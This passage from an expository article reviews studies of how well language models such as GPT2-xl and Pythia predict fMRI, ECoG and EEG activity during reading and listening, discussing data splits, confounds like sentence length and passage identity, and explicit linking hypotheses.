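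They did this with GloVe and a small four-layer GPT-2. For the content-word version, they modified GPT-2 so it couldn't use words' absolute positions. To check how well they had separated grammar from meaning, they trained classifiers to recover grammatical and semantic categories from the models' representations. With the grammar-only models, the classifiers identified the grammatical category correctly more than 95% of the time, but the semantic category only about 25% of the time, compared with 16% for guessing. With the content-only models, they were right over 80% of the time for semantic categories and 45% for grammatical ones, because a word like "walked" reveals its tense and probably its part of speech.

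The brain data came from 51 people listening to *The Little Prince* for about an hour and a half. Both kinds of model predicted activity throughout the classical language network and well beyond it, after Pasquiou and colleagues accounted for loudness, speech rate and word frequency. A text's grammar, without any of its content words, is therefore enough to predict some of the language network's activity. One could not have inferred this from Kauf and colleagues' function-word score of 0.06.

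The two kinds of model share much of what they predict, so Pasquiou and colleagues also measured what each adds to the other. Adding grammar to content raised the correlation by about 5%, but only in a few areas, including parts of the temporal lobes and the inferior frontal gyrus. Adding content to grammar gave a similar gain over a much wider area. In the left half of the brain, the voxels that each kind of model predicted best were mostly different. With GPT-2, the two groups shared only 20% of their combined voxels there, compared with 60% in the right half.

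This helps to explain why scrambling word order lowers the brain score so little in Kauf and colleagues' study. The score is a median over voxels, so an effect confined to a few regions barely changes it. Scrambling also measures only what word order adds once the words are known. Anything that words and grammar both predict can still be predicted after scrambling, and it is easy to credit all of it to the words.

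Pasquiou and colleagues' separation of meaning from grammar is also imperfect. Deleting function words damages meaning too, since a model without "and" and "or" can't tell "A and B" from "A or B". That could partly explain why GPT-2 trained on the full text beat the two restricted versions combined. Some of the apparent grammar effect may also come from sound, because the volunteers were listening. As Pasquiou and colleagues point out, speakers shorten function words and pause at the ends of sentences, and controls for loudness and word timing can't fully remove these effects. Kauf and colleagues' volunteers read silently, so testing a grammar-only model on their scans would avoid most of that problem.

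## How much of the match depends on the test

For all the altered-sentence scores, Kauf and colleagues split the data by sentence, ignoring which passage each sentence came from. So when they tested the map on a sentence about beekeepers, they had usually fitted it to other sentences from the same passage.

### Holding out whole passages

As a check, Kauf and colleagues kept all the sentences from each passage together, in either the fitting set or the test set. The brain score for intact sentences fell from about 0.35 to about 0.10, and the share of variance explained in a typical voxel fell from 12% to 1%.

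Three things could have raised the score when sentences from the same passage appeared in both the training and test sets. GPT2-xl processed each sentence along with the earlier ones in its passage, so its representations of neighbouring sentences overlapped. Brain readings taken close together resemble each other, because the fMRI signal changes slowly and because readers may still be thinking about the previous sentence. A map fitted to sentences about bees should also do better on another sentence about bees than on one about an unfamiliar subject.

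Kauf and colleagues tentatively ruled out the model's overlapping context as the main cause. When they gave GPT2-xl each sentence on its own and split the data by sentence, the score was still about 0.26, or 7% of the variance. They could not separate the other two causes, and suggested doing so by scanning people who read sentences like these in random order, so that related sentences are no longer close together in time.

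Overlapping context explains why random word lists scored well in the design that fitted the map on altered sentences and included passage context. The model also processed the random words that replaced the earlier sentences, and the map could use these shared words to identify the passage and link it to the brain activity recorded during it. When Kauf and colleagues removed this clue by replacing every word with the same word, the score fell almost to chance. Random lists also stopped predicting brain activity when whole passages were held out for testing.

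### A predictor with no language in it

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) tested how well such labels can predict brain activity. Using the same scans, they built a predictor whose only information is which sentences people read close together.

Feghhi and colleagues gave each sentence a list of numbers, with one slot for every sentence in the data set. They put a 1 in the sentence's own slot, then blurred it into the slots of its neighbours in the same passage. With two passages of two sentences each, the four lists might be (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0, 0, 0.4, 0.6). Sentences from the same passage therefore have similar lists, with no overlap between passages.

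When the researchers split the data by sentence, these lists predicted the language network better than GPT2-xl did. The lists accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-xl explained in the 384-sentence set, and 63% in the 243-sentence set. The researchers chose the amount of blurring that worked best, which favours the lists slightly, but one would still expect a predictor without any words to do much worse than GPT2-xl.

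The split also changed which layers of GPT2-xl matched the brain data best. The early and late layers scored best with the sentence split, and the middle layers scored best with whole passages held out. Across layers, scores under the two splits were negatively correlated, at −0.93 in one sentence set and −0.76 in the other.

Feghhi and colleagues warn against splitting by sentence even when the model sees no context, as in Kauf and colleagues' 0.26 result. Sentences from one passage share a topic, so their representations are similar even without context. A map can use that similarity to predict any brain activity that lasted throughout the passage, including activity unrelated to language.

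This matters for the altered sentences too. A scrambled sentence about beekeepers still contains "pollen", which identifies its passage, but "in every to that" could come from any passage. Part of the large gap between the effects of removing content words and scrambling word order may therefore reflect how well each altered sentence identifies its passage. The same doubt applies to the 2019 decoding study wherever sentences from one passage fell into different groups, because the topic information that shuffled training favours would help there.

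### Length, position and single words

Feghhi and colleagues then held out whole passages and asked what GPT2-xl's remaining success consisted of. Each test set had 12 passages on 12 different topics, so other passages on the same broad topics stayed in the fitting set. They measured the share of variance explained by comparing the model's squared error with the error from always predicting the average reading:

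R² = 1 − (model's squared error) / (squared error of the average)

GPT2-xl explained 3.2% of the variance in the larger sentence set and 3.7% in the smaller one. (These figures are higher than Kauf and colleagues' 1% partly because Feghhi and colleagues counted negative scores as zero before averaging over voxels.)

They next built a series of simpler predictors. The simplest used only the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in the passage. They then added word vectors that are the same in every context, followed by vectors for the intended sense of each word (whether "mouse" means the rodent or the computer device, for example). Finally, they added a measure of syntax. For each sentence, they generated 100 others with the same structure and function words but different content words, and averaged GPT2-xl's representations of them, which should cancel out the content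 and leave the structure.

At each step they compared the simple features alone with the same features plus GPT2-xl. The share of GPT2-xl's explained variance that the simple features account for is

1 − [R²(simple features + GPT2-xl) − R²(simple features)] / R²(GPT2-xl)

The table shows how much each addition contributed to this share.

| Features, in the order added | 384-sentence set | 243-sentence set |
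|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Word vectors that ignore context | 42% | 29% |
| Word senses | 5% | 2% |
| Syntactic structure | 4% | 5% |
| Left for GPT2-xl | 10% | 2% |

Adding GPT2-xl to all the simple features raised the variance explained from 3.5% to 3.9% in the larger set, but by only 0.03 percentage points in the smaller one. The results were similar with RoBERTa-Large, which uses context on both sides of a word.

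The order of the steps affects the shares. Longer sentences tend to have more complicated structures, for example, and anything that length and syntax both predict counts towards length. Syntax could predict more than the 4% and 5% credited to it, which are only what it adds after everything else. The analysis matches Kauf and colleagues' finding that single words matter more than their arrangement, but it doesn't show that arrangement matters little to the brain. Feghhi and colleagues caution that with so few sentences their method may be biased against large combinations of features, and that language models might have a bigger advantage in data sets with more recordings per person.

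The consequences for the 2021 result that GPT2-xl reaches the noise ceiling are more serious, because Feghhi and colleagues re-examined all three data sets behind it:

- On the Pereira sentences, length and position accounted for practically everything that GPT2-xl predicted before training. This removes a reason for thinking that the transformer's design is itself brain-like.
- In the electrode recordings, a word's position in its sentence accounted for all of the untrained model's success and 82% of the trained model's.
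- In the story-listening data, GPT2-xl did no better than chance in any of the 60 brain regions once whole stories were held out.

GPT2-xl still predicts some activity for new passages in the Pereira data, but its near-perfect score on that data no longer supports the claim that it captures almost everything predictable about the language network. The reported link between next-word prediction and brain scores also lacks good support now, but Feghhi and colleagues have not refuted it, because they did not retest all 43 models.

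### Four tests instead of one

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, argues that even a good prediction score is not enough, and requires a model to pass four tests:

- **Prediction.** The model's features must predict held-out brain activity better than simple baseline features do, and better than the best of several dummy versions. The dummies include random numbers, features shifted in time and features from shuffled words.
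- **Relations.** A model layer's pattern of relations to the recording sites must resemble the pattern that a real brain site has, more closely than the dummies' patterns do.
- **Removal.** Taking out one kind of information, such as surprisal or phrase boundaries, must harm predictions of the matching brain signal more than predictions of other signals.
- **Reliability.** The model's advantage over the dummies must be large enough relative to how well brain recordings predict one another.

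Jia applied these tests to recordings from electrodes in or on the brain (Brain Treebank, with 10 people, and Podcast ECoG, with nine) and from sensors that pick up the brain's magnetic fields (MEG-MASC, with 11). No comparison passed any test once Jia took the controls into account, and the final verdict in all 146 cases was that the controls could explain the match. Before that, many results had looked positive. In the relations test, 1,224 of 2,304 comparisons showed some similarity between model and brain, and 2,710 of 4,320 removals made predictions worse.

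This is weaker evidence against a match than it sounds, because the models predicted very little in this analysis. Even before the controls, only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the prediction test had a positive correlation with brain activity. We therefore can't learn much from it about the source of the higher scores in other studies. Jia also tested only six fairly small models, the largest with about 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

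It is also unclear whether any real signal could pass all four tests. An artificial signal that Jia planted in simulated data did. Real brain recordings used in place of a model passed the relations test in Brain Treebank but failed it in Podcast ECoG, and Jia did not run the prediction or removal tests on them. Jia acknowledges that strict controls can absorb genuine language effects, and limits the conclusion to the models and recordings tested.

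### What improves while a model trains

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) give a more favourable account of the match, using stricter splits than the 2021 study. They tested eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 checkpoints each. The checkpoints are copies saved during training on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared these with five sets of brain recordings, including Pereira and colleagues' scans. They held out entire topics or stories for testing, which halved the raw score on the Pereira data compared with splitting by sentence.

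The match hardly changed during the first 128 million tokens. It then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion, and stayed roughly level for the rest of training. The models' knowledge of linguistic rules followed a similar course. AlKhamissi and colleagues measured this knowledge with two collections of grammar tests, BLiMP and SyntaxGym, the second of which Levy helped create. Scores on six tests of world knowledge and reasoning, covering school science and physical and social common sense, kept improving long after the match had levelled off. Across checkpoints, grammar scores predicted the match significantly better than scores on those six tests did (p ≈ 0.002).

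Length and position can't easily explain the rise, since untrained models already carry that information. On the Pereira data, training increased the models' match with the language network but barely changed their match with an early visual area. So the models must learn something from text that contributes to the rise.

AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the language network mainly encodes grammatical and compositional structure. That seems to contradict Kauf and colleagues, although Tuckute worked on both papers. But neither group of tests measures word meaning. A model can learn the meaning of "pollen" and still fail a school science question, and it may learn the meanings of common words at about the same time as basic grammar. Any ability that rises early and then levels off would track the match equally well. The match also rose before the grammar scores did. AlKhamissi and colleagues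 suggest that this is because the tests score each answer only as right or wrong, which hides gradual progress, but early learning of word meanings would fit too.

The interpretations conflict even though the data don't. Researchers could decide between them by giving Kauf and colleagues' scrambled sentences to successive training checkpoints, with whole topics held out. If knowledge of grammar drives the match, training should improve the match much more for intact sentences than for scrambled ones.

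AlKhamissi and colleagues also estimated much lower noise ceilings for the two Pereira sets, 0.086 and 0.144, than Kauf and colleagues' 0.32. A correlation equal to these lower ceilings would explain only about 1% to 2% of the variance. SmolLM2-360M, a small model from another family, scored 96% to 114% of the ceiling on the Pereira data. The same model averaged about half the ceiling across all five data sets, so AlKhamissi and colleagues see plenty of room for better models.

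### Stating how theory and measurement connect

These disagreements are hard to settle because a regression with a free weight for each of the model's numbers assumes very little about what the brain is doing, so many different explanations can produce the same score. Levy described this general problem to the linguist Chris Potts in *Podcast episode* (2022). He said researchers must be explicit about their linking hypotheses, the assumptions that connect a theory to a measurement, because "the observables will underspecify at least some of the theoretical parts".

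He also told Potts that he thinks grammatical structures play a significant causal role in understanding language. He believes language models help test this because they show what to expect if explicit grammatical structures play no such role.

Levy considers language models especially useful for estimating what people expect to come next, though they don't match people perfectly. He gave the example of "In the spring and". People tend to continue with another season, but in Google's counts of word sequences, "early" follows the phrase more often than "fall" or "winter".

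Gauthier and Levy (2023), in *The neural dynamics of auditory word recognition and integration*, used a language model in this limited role. Instead of matching its internal states to the brain, they took only its word probabilities and put them into an explicit model of how people recognize spoken words:

P(word | context, sounds so far) ∝ P(word | context) × P(sounds so far | word)

The language model supplies the first term on the right. The second comes from an earlier experiment that measured how often people mistake one speech sound for another. The listener's belief changes with every sound, and in the model, a word counts as recognized once its probability passes a threshold.

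Gauthier and Levy then proposed several linking hypotheses about how recognition affects EEG, the voltage that electrodes on the scalp record. In all of them, the voltage is a sum of delayed responses to features of the speech, including each word's surprisal. In the baseline version, every word causes the same type of response, starting when the word starts. In another, the response starts only when the listener recognizes the word. In a third, the response starts when the word starts, but its shape can differ depending on whether the word is recognized early, in the middle or late.

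They fitted these versions to EEG from 19 people listening to an hour of *The Old Man and the Sea*, and tested them on a held-out quarter of the recordings. The version with different shapes predicted the EEG significantly better than the baseline. It estimated that listeners recognized a third of the words within 64 milliseconds of their start and another third by 159 milliseconds. For words recognized later than that, surprisal had a stronger effect on the voltage, which peaked about 400 milliseconds after the word began.

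Gauthier and Levy found no significant difference in when the response peaked, and delaying its start until the listener recognized the word did not significantly improve the predictions. They inferred that the brain begins fitting a word into its context on a regular schedule, whether or not the listener has recognized it. But the p-values for these two comparisons were 0.044 and 0.039, which many researchers would count as significant, so the evidence for a fixed schedule is not strong.

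A rival version, which grouped words by surprisal instead of recognition time, predicted the EEG equally well. The word-recognition model may therefore be unnecessary, but both hypotheses are explicit enough that researchers can find words on which they disagree. In "he looked at it in disgust", the last word is only moderately surprising, but listeners should recognize it late because "dismay" and "despair" begin similarly. "Knelt" is more surprising, but listeners should recognize it early because its first two sounds rule out most of the likely alternatives. Gauthier and Levy suggest that separating the two accounts will require a more detailed linking hypothesis, perhaps one that represents each word by more than its surprisal.
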